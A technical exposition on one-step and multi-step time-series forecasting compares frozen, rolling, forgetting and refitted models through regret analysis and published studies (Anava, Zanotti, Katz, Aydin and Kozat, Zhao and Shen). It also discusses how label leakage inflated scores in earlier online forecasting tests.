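The formulas so far assume that the parameters never change. Suppose instead that the level of a series follows a random walk whose steps have variance q, and each observation is the level plus noise with variance s². A forecaster who averages the latest w values then has two sources of extra error.

The noise in the w values contributes s²/w, as before. The other source is lag, because the average describes where the level was and not where it is now. The newest movement in the level is missing from all w values, the one before it from all but one of them, and so on back to the oldest, which is missing from a single value. The variance of the resulting error is

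q·[1 + ((w−1)/w)² + … + (1/w)²] ≈ q·w/3.

The total extra error is therefore about

s²/w + q·w/3.

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives a best window of w = √(3s²/q). With s² = 1 and q = 0.0003, the best window is 100 values.

| Window | From noise | From lag | Total extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
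| 30 | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 300 | 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.101 |

Freezing is much worse here. Suppose a forecaster averages 100 values and then keeps that average for 1,000 steps. Movement in the level adds q to the expected squared error at each step, so the extra error rises from 0.02 to about 0.3, with a mean of 0.17. An expanding window that starts with the same 100 values has a lower mean extra error, 0.06, but its error still grows because its old values become less representative of the current level.

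A rolling window is not always better than a frozen model. In a stable series with ten parameters, a rolling window of 100 observations has an extra error of 10/100 = 0.10 at every step, the same as a model frozen after 100 observations. Updating does not reduce the error because each new value only replaces an equally useful old one.

### Forgetting old data gradually

Instead of dropping old values abruptly, a forecaster can reduce their weight a little at each step. Recursive least squares with forgetting does this by multiplying the weight of all past data by a forgetting factor λ, slightly below 1. The arithmetic resembles the fading factor for scores, but λ changes the forecasts themselves. For a model with one parameter b and input x(t), the method described by Bacher, Bergsteinsson and colleagues, in *Onlineforecast*, comes down to two formulas:

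R(t) = λ·R(t−1) + x(t)²

b(t) = b(t−1) + x(t)·[y(t) − x(t)·b(t−1)] / R(t).

R(t) measures how much information the forecaster has accumulated. As it grows, each new error changes the parameter less. With λ = 1, the method gives the same answer as refitting on all past data, without storing those data. In the small autoregression at the start, the parameter was 0.5 and R was 8 when the value 3 arrived after an input of 4. The forecast was 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the error was 1. R becomes 8 + 4² = 24, and the parameter becomes 0.5 + 4 × 1/24 = 0.67, the same as in the full refit.

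With λ below 1, R stops growing and the model keeps adapting. For the drifting level, the extra error is approximately s²·(1−λ)/2 + q/(2(1−λ)), which is smallest at 1−λ = √(q/s²). In the example, this gives λ of about 0.983 and an extra error of 0.017, slightly lower than the 0.020 of the best window. A Kalman filter given the true s² and q would converge to the same weighting. If the noise and the movements are normally distributed, no forecaster that uses only past values can do better in the long run.

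In practice nobody knows q, so λ or w must be chosen from data. Bacher and colleagues choose λ by minimising the root mean squared error over a past period, and suggest repeating this every week or so for hourly forecasts. They note that the forecasts within that period are genuine except for the choice of λ and a few similar settings. They consider overfitting very unlikely with so few settings, but a fair comparison with a frozen model should still fix λ before the test begins.

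### Regret

The theory so far assumes a particular kind of series. Researchers in online learning, a branch of machine learning, prefer guarantees that hold for almost any series. Their usual measure is regret, the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed parameters chosen in hindsight:

regret(T) = Σ loss of the forecaster − min over fixed parameters of Σ loss with those parameters.

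Average regret is regret divided by T. With squared loss, it equals the forecaster's CumMSE minus that of the best fixed parameters. If regret grows more slowly than T, for example like ln(T) or √T, average regret shrinks towards zero.

The comparator in this definition is the best fixed parameter in hindsight, which, unlike the frozen model's parameter, can be found only after seeing the test values. In the small autoregression, suppose the test values are 3 and then 2. The frozen model, with a = 0.5, has squared errors of 1 and 0.25, and the refitted one has 1 and 0. The best fixed parameter is 0.72, which gives a total squared error of 0.04. The regret is therefore 1.21 for the frozen model and 0.96 for the refitted one.

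The parameters that are best in hindsight have a lower total error than even the true ones, because they partly fit the noise. For the example with ten parameters, 100 training values and 900 test steps, the expected totals are as follows.

| Forecaster | Total squared error | CumMSE | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed parameters in hindsight | 890 | 0.989 | 0 |
| True parameters | 900 | 1.000 | 0.011 |
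| Refitted at every step | 923 | 1.026 | 0.037 |
| Frozen after 100 values | 990 | 1.100 | 0.111 |

Regret in this sense is closely related to the BIC penalty. In *On Sequentially Normalized Maximum Likelihood Models*, Roos and Rissanen use "regret" for the gap in negative log-likelihood between a sequential method and the best-fitting model, and list BIC's (k/2)·ln(n) as an approximation to it. With normal noise of variance s², the negative log-likelihood is the squared error divided by 2s², plus a constant, so the approximation becomes k·s²·ln(n) in squared error.

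### Guarantees for online autoregressive models

*Online Learning for Time Series Prediction* (Anava, Hazan and colleagues, 2013) applies regret analysis to ARMA models, which forecast from recent values and recent noise terms. A forecaster cannot observe the noise terms, so it cannot compute an ARMA forecast even with the right parameters. The paper instead uses a pure autoregression with additional lags, which can approximate the ARMA model closely. The number of additional lags grows with the logarithm of T.

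They gave two ways of updating the parameters after each forecast. One is an ordinary gradient step. The other, the online Newton step, also rescales the gradient using a matrix built from all past gradients, much as R does in recursive least squares. For squared loss, the regret of the Newton version grows no faster than k·ln(T) + q·ln²(T), where k is the number of lagged values in the ARMA model and q is the number of lagged noise terms (not the drift variance above). The gradient version works for a wider class of losses, but its regret bound grows like √T.

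The guarantee requires bounded values, bounded parameters and noise that has a mean of zero and is independent from step to step. The noise need not be normally distributed or have constant variance. Anava and colleagues also allowed arbitrary noise, but then they could only compare their methods with the parameters that generated the series, which may not be the best in hindsight.

These bounds omit a constant factor, so we can learn little from them about any particular test. With k = 5, q = 2 and T = 10,000, the bound is about 216 if the constant is 1, or an average regret of at most 0.02 per step. For an autoregression with ten lags and a noise variance of 0.09, the formula k·s²·ln(T) gives an extra error from learning of only 0.0008 per step. The bound is much larger because it covers series that are far less well behaved.

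Anava and colleagues plotted the average squared error over time, which is CumMSE. They used ten lags and averaged the results for artificial data over 20 runs. On a stable ARMA series, the Newton version was the best of the online methods, and its average error quickly approached the noise variance of 0.09. It also did best when the parameters changed slowly. They reported good results for their methods after an abrupt change halfway through, although a regret bound against fixed parameters does not guarantee this. The online methods had an advantage on monthly sea-surface temperatures. Every method did poorly on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index, and they concluded that ARMA was probably the wrong model.

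None of these experiments included a frozen model. The researchers described one baseline, the Yule-Walker method, as offline, but they gave it all the values up to that point before each forecast, so in effect it had an expanding window. Its weaker results under drift are evidence against weighting all past data equally, but the experiments do not show how much worse a frozen model would have done than an updated one.

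### Low regret and models trained beforehand

An online forecaster with low regret can still do worse than a model trained in advance. If the frozen model has the same form, its parameters are among the fixed choices used to define regret, so its total loss cannot be lower than that of the best fixed choice. The online forecaster's total loss can therefore exceed the frozen model's, but by no more than the regret.

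For example, suppose a frozen model with ten parameters has already learned from 100,000 values of the same stable series. Its extra error is 0.0001 per step. An online forecaster that starts from nothing accumulates about 69 in extra error over 1,000 steps, or 0.07 per step. Its average regret will approach zero, but it is clearly worse in this test. The regret bound does not compare the online forecaster with a frozen model of a different form, such as a large neural network. An autoregression can have almost no regret against the best autoregression and still forecast badly, as with the S&P 500 returns.

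*Adaptive Prediction Theory Combining Offline and Online Learning* (Li and Guo, 2025) analyses a method that combines the two approaches by estimating some parameters in advance, keeping them fixed, and updating only those that may drift. The paper shows why updating matters with a parameter that rises by 1/(t+1) at step t. The increases shrink, but their sum has no limit (it is about 7.5 after 1,000 steps), so the average squared error of a frozen model grows without bound even if there is no noise and its other parameters are exactly right. With updating, the average squared error stays within a constant multiple of the noise variance.

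To reduce early errors, their method runs many copies of the updated part from different starting values and gives more weight to those that have forecast well. In a simulation, using 500 copies gave a lower average error than using a single copy, which started badly but still ended up better than fixed parameters. Both versions used parameters estimated in advance, so the simulation tests the value of good starting points, not of offline training as a whole. It also covers only one artificial system, which the researchers designed themselves.

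### Dynamic regret

When parameters drift, the best fixed parameters are a weak standard. Dynamic regret replaces them with a comparator that can change at every step. In the drifting-level example, a natural comparator is the true level at each step, and the average dynamic regret is then the extra error above the noise. The table gives both kinds of regret for 1,000 test steps, with s² = 1 and q = 0.0003.

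| Forecaster | Average dynamic regret | Average static regret |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting, λ = 0.983 | 0.017 | −0.032 |
| Rolling window of 100 | 0.020 | −0.029 |
| Best constant level in hindsight | 0.049 | 0 |
| Expanding window | 0.062 | 0.013 |
| Frozen average of 100 values | 0.170 | 0.121 |

The best constant level has an extra error of about q·T/6, because the true level wanders around it. The rolling window has negative static regret because it beats even this constant, which is chosen with full knowledge of the test. The expanding window has a small static regret of 0.013, but its extra error is three times that of the rolling window.

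Dynamic regret per step usually does not shrink to zero. As long as the level keeps moving, the rolling window's extra error stays at 0.02 per step, so its total dynamic regret grows in proportion to T. In *Continuous-time Online Learning via Mean-Field Neural Networks*, Bayraktar, Han and Zhang (2026) found the same difficulty for neural networks that learn from continuously changing random data. They did not expect regret to grow more slowly than time in the general case, and proved bounds proportional to time for both static and dynamic regret. The static comparator also needed special mathematical treatment because it depends on future data. To test whether updating helped in practice, they measured out-of-sample accuracy instead of regret, and online learning was significantly more accurate than static optimisation in their simulations.

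## Refitting schedules and fair comparison

A score such as CumMSE measures a model together with its refitting policy, which sets when, on which data and how fully the analyst re-estimates the model. A frozen autoregression and one refitted after every value are different forecasters with separate scores, even though they use the same formula. If two models have different policies, their scores alone are not enough to separate the effect of the models from the effect of the policies.

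### One model under two policies

Zhdanov and Kalnishkan forecast whether a series would rise, fall or stay within a narrow band, using a logistic regression on the ten previous observations. They ran the same model in a frozen version and a version refitted at every step. DEC-PKT and LBL-PKT count packets of internet traffic per second over one hour. C4 and C9 are monthly transport series, and E5 and E8 are daily ones. The losses are mean Brier losses on the last two thirds of each series.

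| Series | Frozen | Refitted at every step | Average of last ten outcomes | Seconds, frozen | Seconds, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEC-PKT | 0.461 | 0.458 | 0.581 | 0.4 | 2,040 |
| LBL-PKT | 0.477 | 0.476 | 0.571 | 0.4 | 2,404 |
| C4 | 0.768 | 0.682 | 0.690 | 0.02 | 4 |
| C9 | 0.977 | 0.712 | 0.651 | 0.03 | 11 |
| E5 | 0.310 | 0.306 | 0.582 | 1.1 | 447 |
| E8 | 0.313 | 0.280 | 0.697 | 0.1 | 83 |

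Refitting lowered the loss on all six series, by 27% on C9, 11% on both C4 and E8, and about 1% or less on the others. On DEC-PKT, refitting took 2,040 seconds and lowered the loss by less than 1%. An hour of one-second counts has about 3,600 values, and the test forecast about 2,400 of them, so each forecast took roughly 0.85 seconds. On LBL-PKT each forecast took about a second, so the laptop could only just have kept up with the one-second counts.

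Updating the model helped most on C9, but both the frozen and updated versions scored worse there than the average of the last ten outcomes and than constant probabilities of one third, which scored 0.667. A table with only the two versions would have shown a large benefit from updating without showing that neither was worth using.

A forecaster can also be updated without refitting it from scratch. One of Zhdanov and Kalnishkan's online algorithms keeps a few running sums and revises them after each value. On DEC-PKT its loss was 0.459, between those of the frozen and refitted logistic regressions, and it took 0.6 seconds. They concluded that online methods did better than the frozen one. This is true of the two versions of logistic regression, but the frozen version beat their own online algorithms on LBL-PKT (0.477 against 0.481) and E5 (0.310 against 0.345). Without frozen copies of those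 algorithms, we can't tell whether updating failed to help them or whether their form suited these two series less well.

### Different models under different policies

Aydin and Kozat varied the models and the policies together when they tested their hybrid model. Their online test used four datasets. In Bank, the task is to predict from 32 inputs the share of customers who leave a simulated bank queue unserved. Elevators concerns the control of an F16 aircraft, and Kinematics and Pumadyn come from simulated robot arms. Elevators has 16,599 rows and the others have 8,192 each.

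Their hybrid, LSTM-SGBDT, feeds the output of an LSTM into a set of decision trees and trains both parts together, while the "disjoint" model trains them separately. A year later, Aydin and colleagues repeated the test with a different hybrid, LSTM-SX, which adds the forecasts of an LSTM and a SARIMAX model. It learns by particle filtering, a method that keeps many candidate sets of parameters and gives more weight to those that have forecast well. The table gives the CumMSE at the last step from both papers.

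| Model | Learning during the test | Data | Bank | Elevators | Kinematics | Pumadyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | nothing to learn | raw | 0.0307 | 0.0714 | 0.1305 | 0.0218 |
| SARIMAX | Kalman filter | raw | 0.0183 | 0.0465 | 0.0897 | 0.0107 |
| Feed-forward network | every step | standardised | 0.0165 | 0.0043 | 0.0766 | 0.0019 |
| LightGBM | refit every 50 rows | raw | 0.0203 | 0.0234 | 0.0991 | 0.0143 |
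| LSTM | every step | standardised | 0.0190 | 0.0119 | 0.0884 | 0.0094 |
| Disjoint | refit every 50 rows | standardised | 0.0236 | 0.0650 | 0.1102 | 0.0160 |
| LSTM-SGBDT | every step | standardised | 0.0151 | 0.000027 | 0.0787 | 0.0009 |
| LSTM-SX | every step | standardised | 0.0129 | 0.0098 | 0.0627 | 0.0013 |

The baseline scores shared by both papers are identical. The later paper leaves out LSTM-SGBDT, which had a lower error than LSTM-SX on Elevators and Pumadyn. It also describes the results on Elevators as close, although LSTM-SX's error was more than twice the feed-forward network's.

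The refitting policies differ from row to row. Aydin and Kozat attributed LightGBM's weak results mainly to its need for full refitting. The delay between refits probably explains little of this weakness, at least if the data are stable. LightGBM was refitted every 50 data rows, so its forecasts used about 25 fewer data rows on average than with a refit at every step. For a linear model with 32 parameters and 1,000 past data rows, missing 25 of them raises the expected squared error by less than 0.1% of the noise variance. This is only a rough guide because decision trees are not linear models, but LightGBM's error on Bank was 23% above the feed-forward network's.

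It is also unclear whether the SARIMAX baseline updated its coefficients during the test. If it used one of the usual formulations, which keep the coefficients out of the filter's state, they may have stayed fixed, making the baseline a frozen model in an online test.

No model in the test has a frozen copy. The scores therefore cannot show how much any of the models gained from learning online.

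### Impossible errors and missing time order

The Elevators column of the table cannot be right as it stands. Both papers give the range of the targets as 0.012 to 0.078. A naive forecast repeats an earlier target, so its error cannot exceed 0.066, or 0.0044 when squared. The reported figure is 0.0714, which is about 16 times the squared limit and too high even for a root mean squared error.

Always forecasting the middle of the range, 0.045, would give a mean squared error of at most 0.0011. Every model in the column except LSTM-SGBDT has a larger error. The entries are probably on different scales. Some models received standardised data and others raw data, and it is unclear from either paper whether the researchers converted all the errors back to the original units. Different scales would not fully explain the column, since the naive forecast supposedly used raw data. On Elevators, LSTM-SGBDT's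 error was 160 times smaller than the next best. A mismatch of units explains this gap more simply than Aydin and Kozat's interpretation, which was that the baselines could not keep learning from new data.

The rows may also have no time order. Neither paper says that consecutive rows follow one another in time. Both describe Bank, Kinematics and Pumadyn as simulations, and Aydin and colleagues say Bank comes from a collection of regression datasets. If the rows are in random order, the naive forecast is just the target from another row, and its mean squared error is twice the variance of the targets. Always forecasting the average would have an error equal to the variance, half the naive score.

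| Dataset | Half the naive score | Models with a lower error |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.0154 | LSTM-SGBDT, LSTM-SX |
| Kinematics | 0.0653 | LSTM-SX |
| Pumadyn | 0.0109 | all except naive, LightGBM and disjoint |

So either the rows of Bank and Kinematics have an order that the papers do not describe, or most of the tuned models did worse than a constant forecast. If the rows have no order, there can be no concept drift, and the test measures only how quickly each model learns from a shuffled sample.

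### The same models, frozen

The M4 test by the same researchers used all 414 hourly series and 500 randomly chosen series each from the daily and yearly sets. The models were now frozen, and they forecast the last 48 hours, 14 days or 6 years of each series one step at a time. The score changed from CumMSE to the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the error as a percentage of the true value. MAPE can be averaged over series with different units.

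| Model | Hourly | Daily | Yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 50.9% | 9.61% | 67.2% |
| SARIMAX | 15.5% | 5.43% | 20.0% |
| Feed-forward network | 19.4% | 2.94% | 22.4% |
| LightGBM | 19.5% | 1.60% | 38.9% |
| LSTM | 20.3% | 6.45% | 18.0% |
| Disjoint | 37.6% | 7.86% | 56.9% |
| LSTM-SGBDT | 12.3% | 1.66% | 15.9% |
| LSTM-SX | 13.8% | 1.58% | 14.1% |

LightGBM had a higher error than the feed-forward network on all four datasets in the online test. When frozen, it had a much lower error than the network on the daily series, about the same error on the hourly series and a higher error on the yearly series. These results don't establish that LightGBM suits the offline regime better, because the data, the score, the test length and the regime all changed between the two comparisons, and no model appears in both regimes on the same data.

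### How often refitting pays

Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024) used one family of models, exponential smoothing, and varied only the refitting schedule. These models forecast from a running level and, where needed, a trend and a seasonal pattern. An analyst can update a model's form (which components it has and how they combine), its smoothing parameters (how fast each component follows new data) and its initial states (where the components start).

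In *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, Katz (2026) tested how often to choose a model's form afresh, using the monthly M4 series and the M5 competition's daily Walmart sales data. The tests on the monthly series forecast three months ahead from 36 successive origins, with the form chosen again at intervals of 1 to 12 months. Choosing it less often than every month gave similar or better accuracy and took much less computing.

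Katz ran a related test on 47,982 monthly M4 series, also with 36 origins and a horizon of three months. Each forecast used a rolling window of 36 months. Every policy re-estimated the parameters every month, and the policies differed in when they chose the form again from up to twelve candidates. Two of them had no fixed schedule:

- The score-gap trigger compares the current form with all the candidates on the last 12 months of the window, once every six months. It switches to the best candidate if the gap is large enough.
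- The tracking signal divides a smoothed average of recent errors, with their signs, by a smoothed average of their sizes. It moves towards 1 or −1 when the forecasts keep missing in the same direction, and beyond a limit it prompts a new choice of form.

Both policies also choose again when the form is eight months old. The score is the mean absolute error divided by the typical year-to-year change in the series, and the table shows it relative to the policy that chooses every month.

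| Choice of form | Choices per series | Relative error | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 36 | 1.0000 | 1.00 |
| Every 4 months | 9 | 1.0000 | 0.28 |
| Every 8 months | 5 | 1.0006 | 0.17 |
| Every 12 months | 3 | 1.0022 | 0.11 |
| Once only | 1 | 1.0087 | 0.06 |
| Score-gap trigger | 5.1 | 1.0022 | 0.28 |
| Tracking signal | 9.0 | 0.9998 | 0.27 |

Katz decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.5% as negligible, and every fixed schedule from 2 to 12 months fell within that margin. Even the policy that chose the model form only once kept re-estimating its parameters, so none of these forecasters was frozen, and the study does not show how much accuracy is lost by freezing one.

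Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, included frozen models. The study tested ten global models, each trained on many series at once, including LightGBM, a linear regression and several neural networks. The models forecast retail sales on 28,298 daily series from M5, for the next 28 days, and on 15,053 weekly series from VN1, a 2024 competition, for the next 13 weeks. Retraining intervals ranged from 7 to 364 days on M5 and from 1 to 52 weeks on VN1, and the models stayed the same between retrainings. Models with the longest interval were never retrained during the year-long test.

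Except for CatBoost, a tree-based method, the models' accuracy barely depended on the retraining schedule. Even without any retraining, their errors rose by less than 5%, and on VN1 many models became more accurate when Zanotti retrained them less often. Forecasts of uncertainty worsened more, and on M5 they got steadily worse as retraining became rarer, by up to 5 or 6%.

Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%, and not retraining at all cut it by about 90% on average. On M5, the neural networks' computing time fell by only about half, however rarely Zanotti retrained them, perhaps because making the forecasts took much of that time. Zanotti estimated that, for a retailer about the size of Walmart, computing daily forecasts would cost about $750,000 with weekly retraining and $250,000 with none.

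The follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025), added daily M4 series and measured stability, meaning how little the forecast for a given date changes from one origin to the next. When global models were retrained less often, their point forecasts were as stable or more stable.

In the same study, however, exponential smoothing models fitted to one M5 series at a time lost accuracy steadily as retraining became less frequent. The apparent conflict with Spiliotis and Petropoulos may come from a difference in updating policies. Zanotti either updated a model completely or left it as it was, whereas Spiliotis and Petropoulos also tried schedules that kept the model's form and updated its smoothing parameters or initial states. Keeping the form fixed may do little harm if the parameters are still updated.

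### One-step forecasts and drifting data

None of these studies mainly tested one-step forecasts. In a 28-day test, the one-step error is one of the 28 errors in the average. If all the steps had equal squared errors and refitting changed only the first, a 10% rise in the one-step squared error would raise the average by less than 0.4%. A refitting schedule could therefore affect one-step forecasts a good deal while barely changing the average.

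Results from longer horizons can also have the wrong sign for one-step-ahead forecasts. Katz broke down the errors by horizon, up to 18 months, for 38,134 of the longer series. Compared with choosing the form every eight months, the score-gap trigger had a scaled error about 0.005 higher at one month ahead but about 0.009 lower at 18 months ahead. Katz attributes this to recent data largely determining a short forecast, while the trend and seasonal pattern matter more further out.

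The gains in stability do not apply to one-step forecasting. A one-step forecaster issues only one forecast for each date, so there is no earlier forecast to compare it with. The usual stability formula divides by the horizon minus one, so here it would divide by zero.

The results on global models also come from stable data. Zanotti names this as a limitation and suggests that stable demand explains why the forecasts lost so little accuracy over time. Katz tested artificial series with sudden changes. After an abrupt and lasting shift, the policy that chose the model's form at every review did best. After an outlier or a short burst, policies that rarely updated the model did best because the others adjusted to a disturbance that soon ended. In a real series, the forecaster does not know at the time which of these has happened.

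The table uses the approximations from the theory of updating to estimate the average extra squared error of one-step forecasts over 900 test steps. It covers the two series from the earlier examples, the stable one with ten parameters and the one with a drifting level. Refits on the stable series use all past data, starting from 100 values, and refits on the drifting series average the latest 100 values.

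| Refit every | Stable series | Drifting level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| 20 steps | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| 100 steps | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| 300 steps | 0.046 | 0.065 |
| Never | 0.100 | 0.155 |

Refitting every 20 steps is almost as good as refitting at every step in both series. This agrees with the published finding that moderately infrequent refitting does little harm. That finding does not mean that freezing is safe, because the extra error on the drifting level keeps growing while the model stays unchanged. If the drift were ten times as fast, refitting every 20 steps would add nearly 0.03 to the error instead of 0.003.

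### The same schedule for every model

The most direct way to fix Aydin and Kozat's online test would be to update every model on the same schedule. They could have updated the neural networks only every 50 rows, as they did LightGBM. The test would then show which model forecasts better when all are re-estimated equally often.

A common refitting schedule doesn't specify what "re-estimated" means. A model could take one gradient step or be fully refitted at every step, and these use the data very differently, so a fair report has to state how fully each model was updated as well as when. A common schedule can also suit one type of model better. Short intervals make slow models impractical, while long ones remove the main advantage of models that can learn from each value with little compute.

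### The same computing budget

Someone who has to run the forecaster may care more about accuracy for a given amount of computing. *The cost of ensembling* (Zanotti, 2025) reports error and computing time for ten single models and for averages of several models. With weekly retraining on M5, LightGBM had a scaled error of 0.755 and took 44,429 seconds, while the linear regression had an error of 0.760 and took 11,373 seconds. In the same computing time, an analyst could have retrained the linear regression almost four times as often.

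On M5, an average of the two most accurate models had a point-forecast error of 0.741 and took 59,846 seconds. XGBoost, another tree-based method, had a slightly lower error on its own (0.739) and took about a quarter of the time. Zanotti reports that averages of the most accurate models consistently beat single models, but for point forecasts on M5 they did not beat the best single model. On VN1, the two-model average had an error of 1.478, against 1.554 for the best single model.

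An adaptive schedule can also lose its advantage when it is compared with a fixed schedule that makes the same number of updates. In Katz's test, choosing the model's form when a tracking signal triggered it gave a lower error than choosing it every eight months, but it made nine choices per series and the fixed schedule made only five. When Katz compared it with a schedule that also made nine choices, one every four months, the advantage disappeared at every horizon from 3 to 18 months, so the gain had come from choosing more often rather than at better times.

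Running time in seconds is an imperfect measure of computation because it depends on the hardware and on how well the code is written. Logistic regression took 2,040 seconds on DEC-PKT, for example, but that was on a laptop with 2 gigabytes of memory. Counting refits avoids this problem but treats refitting a small linear model as equal to refitting a large neural network. Reported times also differ in what they include. One of Aydin and Kozat's timing tables leaves out tuning, which can take longer than training.

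A forecaster without a fixed budget can put a price on refitting. Katz proposes choosing the form again when

q·K·c_B > c_R,

where q is the probability that the present form is inadequate, K is the number of future periods affected, c_B is the avoidable loss per period and c_R is the cost of the new choice. If q is 0.2, K is 12 and the avoidable loss is $50 a month, a new choice is worthwhile if it costs less than $120. In practice, q and c_B are hard to estimate.

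### The best schedule for each model, chosen beforehand

Another option is to choose a schedule for each model separately. The analyst splits the series into three parts and trains each model on the earliest. The analyst then runs each model through the test-then-train loop on the middle part, once for each candidate schedule. Each model keeps its lowest-scoring schedule for the final part, and the report uses the scores from that part.

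A comparison is fair only if the refitting schedule is chosen without using the test period. Zanotti used errors from the test year to calculate the "optimal" retraining interval for each series, and found about three to four weeks on M5 and eight to ten weeks on VN1. These intervals would have worked best, but nobody could have identified them at the start. With ten schedules to choose from, almost every series will have one that looks best by luck alone.

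In Katz, the score-gap trigger picks the best of up to twelve forms on 12 months of data and measures its advantage on the same 12 months, so luck in the selection exaggerates the advantage. At a three-month horizon, forecasts made when the trigger fired had an average scaled error of 0.714, higher than the fixed schedule's 0.687 at the same moments.

Even a properly chosen schedule may not suit the test. If the middle part of the data is stable, the analyst will probably choose to refit rarely or never, and the model will then be slow to react to drift in the final part. A fair score should include the resulting errors, because the schedule has to be chosen in advance. The result also depends on where the analyst splits the data, so the comparison is worth repeating with several splits.

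### Every model under every schedule

The most informative design runs every model under every schedule, including one that keeps the model frozen. Suppose two models have the following final CumMSE values.

| Model | Frozen | Refitted every 50 steps | Refitted every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| B | 1.10 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

A paper that compared a frozen A with a fully refitted B would report an advantage of 0.10 for B. The table shows that B is worse by 0.10 when both are frozen, and that full refitting lowers B's error by 0.20 but A's by only 0.05. A is therefore the better choice for someone who cannot refit, and B for someone who can. Refitting B every 50 steps achieves 0.17 of the 0.20 improvement.

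The frozen model has to start from the same training data as the updated ones. Its settings should be tuned for training once, because a learning rate that works well for small online steps may work poorly there. Chance features of the training sample keep affecting a frozen model's forecasts, so averaging its scores over several freezing dates gives a fairer figure.

Zanotti came close to this design, with ten schedules for almost every model, but the main charts show each model's error relative to its own error under the most frequent schedule. Readers can see how each model's error changes when it is refitted less often, but they need the absolute errors to tell which model has the lowest error under a given schedule.

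The drawback is the amount of computing. Testing the seven models of Aydin and Kozat under three schedules on four datasets would take 76 runs, since the naive forecast needs only one per dataset. Refitting LightGBM at every step on Bank would take about 8,000 refits instead of about 160. If that is too many, leaving the cell empty is better than filling it with a score from a different schedule.

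## When each observation becomes available, and how information leaks

Every refitting schedule assumes that the forecaster has the true values by the time it refits. One-step-ahead forecasting nearly always meets this assumption, because the true value for each forecast arrives before the next forecast is due. Testing the model on each value before training on it is then enough to keep it from learning that value too early.

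With a longer horizon, the forecaster issues new forecasts while still waiting for the true values of old ones. Machine learning researchers call these values labels and the wait label delay. A test that ignores the delay lets a model learn from values that a real forecaster would not have yet. This is one form of information leakage, which occurs when a forecast, or the model behind it, uses data that would not have been available when the forecast was due.

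### The timeline four steps ahead

Suppose that a model forecasts the next four values at every time step, so the horizon H is 4.

| Time | Forecast issued | Latest forecast with a complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | y(11) to y(14) | issued at 6, for y(7) to y(10) |
| 11 | y(12) to y(15) | issued at 7, for y(8) to y(11) |
| 12 | y(13) to y(16) | issued at 8, for y(9) to y(12) |
| 13 | y(14) to y(17) | issued at 9, for y(10) to y(13) |
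| 14 | y(15) to y(18) | issued at 10, for y(11) to y(14) |

The outcomes predicted by the forecast issued at time 10 are not all known until time 14. By then the model has issued forecasts at times 11, 12 and 13 without learning fully from that one. In general, the newest complete training example at time t comes from the forecast issued at time t−H.

Part of the answer arrives sooner, because at time 11 the forecaster has the actual value for the first of the four steps it predicted at time 10. *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage* (Lau, Shao and Yeung, 2025) proposed a method called DSOF that uses this partial answer. DSOF fills in the three missing values with the model's own newer forecasts and trains on the mixture. It also keeps retraining on recent examples whose answers are complete. With H = 1 there is nothing to fill in, because the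 first value is the whole answer.

Another way to avoid the delay is to train a model to predict one step ahead and feed its forecasts back in as inputs until it reaches the fourth step. Each new value then completes a training example, whatever the horizon. Zhao and Shen (2025), in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, note that errors build up as such a model reuses its own forecasts. Models that forecast all H values at once tend to be more accurate at long horizons, but their labels arrive later.

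### How earlier tests leaked

FSNet (2022) and OneNet (2023) are neural forecasters designed to learn online. FSNet adjusts the filters of a convolutional network after each error, and OneNet combines two networks, one that follows each series through time and one that looks at relations between series. Lau and colleagues set out the order of events in the tests that researchers had used for both. With H = 4 and five input values, it runs as follows:

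1. At time 10, the model reads y(3) to y(7) and forecasts y(8) to y(11), although y(8), y(9) and y(10) have already happened.
2. At time 11, y(11) arrives. The test scores the forecast, and the model then trains on the same four values.
3. The updated model reads y(4) to y(8) and forecasts y(9) to y(12).
4. At time 12, the test scores this forecast, although the model trained on y(9), y(10) and y(11) one step earlier.

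Three of the four scored values were therefore already in the model's training data. In general, this share is (H−1)/H, which is 96% for H = 24, 98% for H = 48 and zero for H = 1.

Zhao and Shen describe the same procedure but date the forecast differently. In their account, the model forecasts y(9) to y(12) at time 8, straight after its last input, and has by then trained on y(8) to y(11), three of which lie in the future. The calculation is identical under the other timing, but there the model forecasts values that have already occurred.

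### What the leak was worth

Zhao and Shen measured the effect by running the same models under two update rules. Let X(t) be the inputs at time t and Y(t) the H values that follow. Before each forecast, the model takes one gradient step on a single example:

- delayed rule: train on X(t−H) and Y(t−H), the latest complete example;
- leaky rule: train on X(t−1) and Y(t−1), as the earlier tests did.

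Zhao and Shen tested FSNet, OneNet and PatchTST (a transformer network) on five datasets at horizons of 24, 48 and 96. ETTh2 and ETTm1 contain measurements from electricity transformers, and the other three datasets cover weather, the electricity use of 321 clients, and road traffic. They report that the delayed rule had a mean squared error 107% higher on average. OneNet's error on ETTh2 at H = 24, for example, rose from 0.532 to 2.965. The simple average of the 45 percentage gaps in their table is about 180%, so they must have averaged in some other way.

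The leak also changed which forecaster looked best. The table compares OneNet under both rules with a frozen PatchTST from the same paper, at H = 24.

| Dataset | OneNet, leaky rule | OneNet, delayed rule | PatchTST, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 0.532 | 2.965 | 2.880 |
| ETTm1 | 0.173 | 1.335 | 0.549 |
| Weather | 0.379 | 0.861 | 0.746 |
| Electricity | 2.074 | 9.757 | 4.207 |
| Traffic | 0.364 | 0.462 | 0.378 |

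Across all three horizons, OneNet beat the frozen PatchTST in 13 of 15 cases with leaked labels and in none without them. FSNet also lost to the frozen PatchTST in all 15 cases under the delayed rule.

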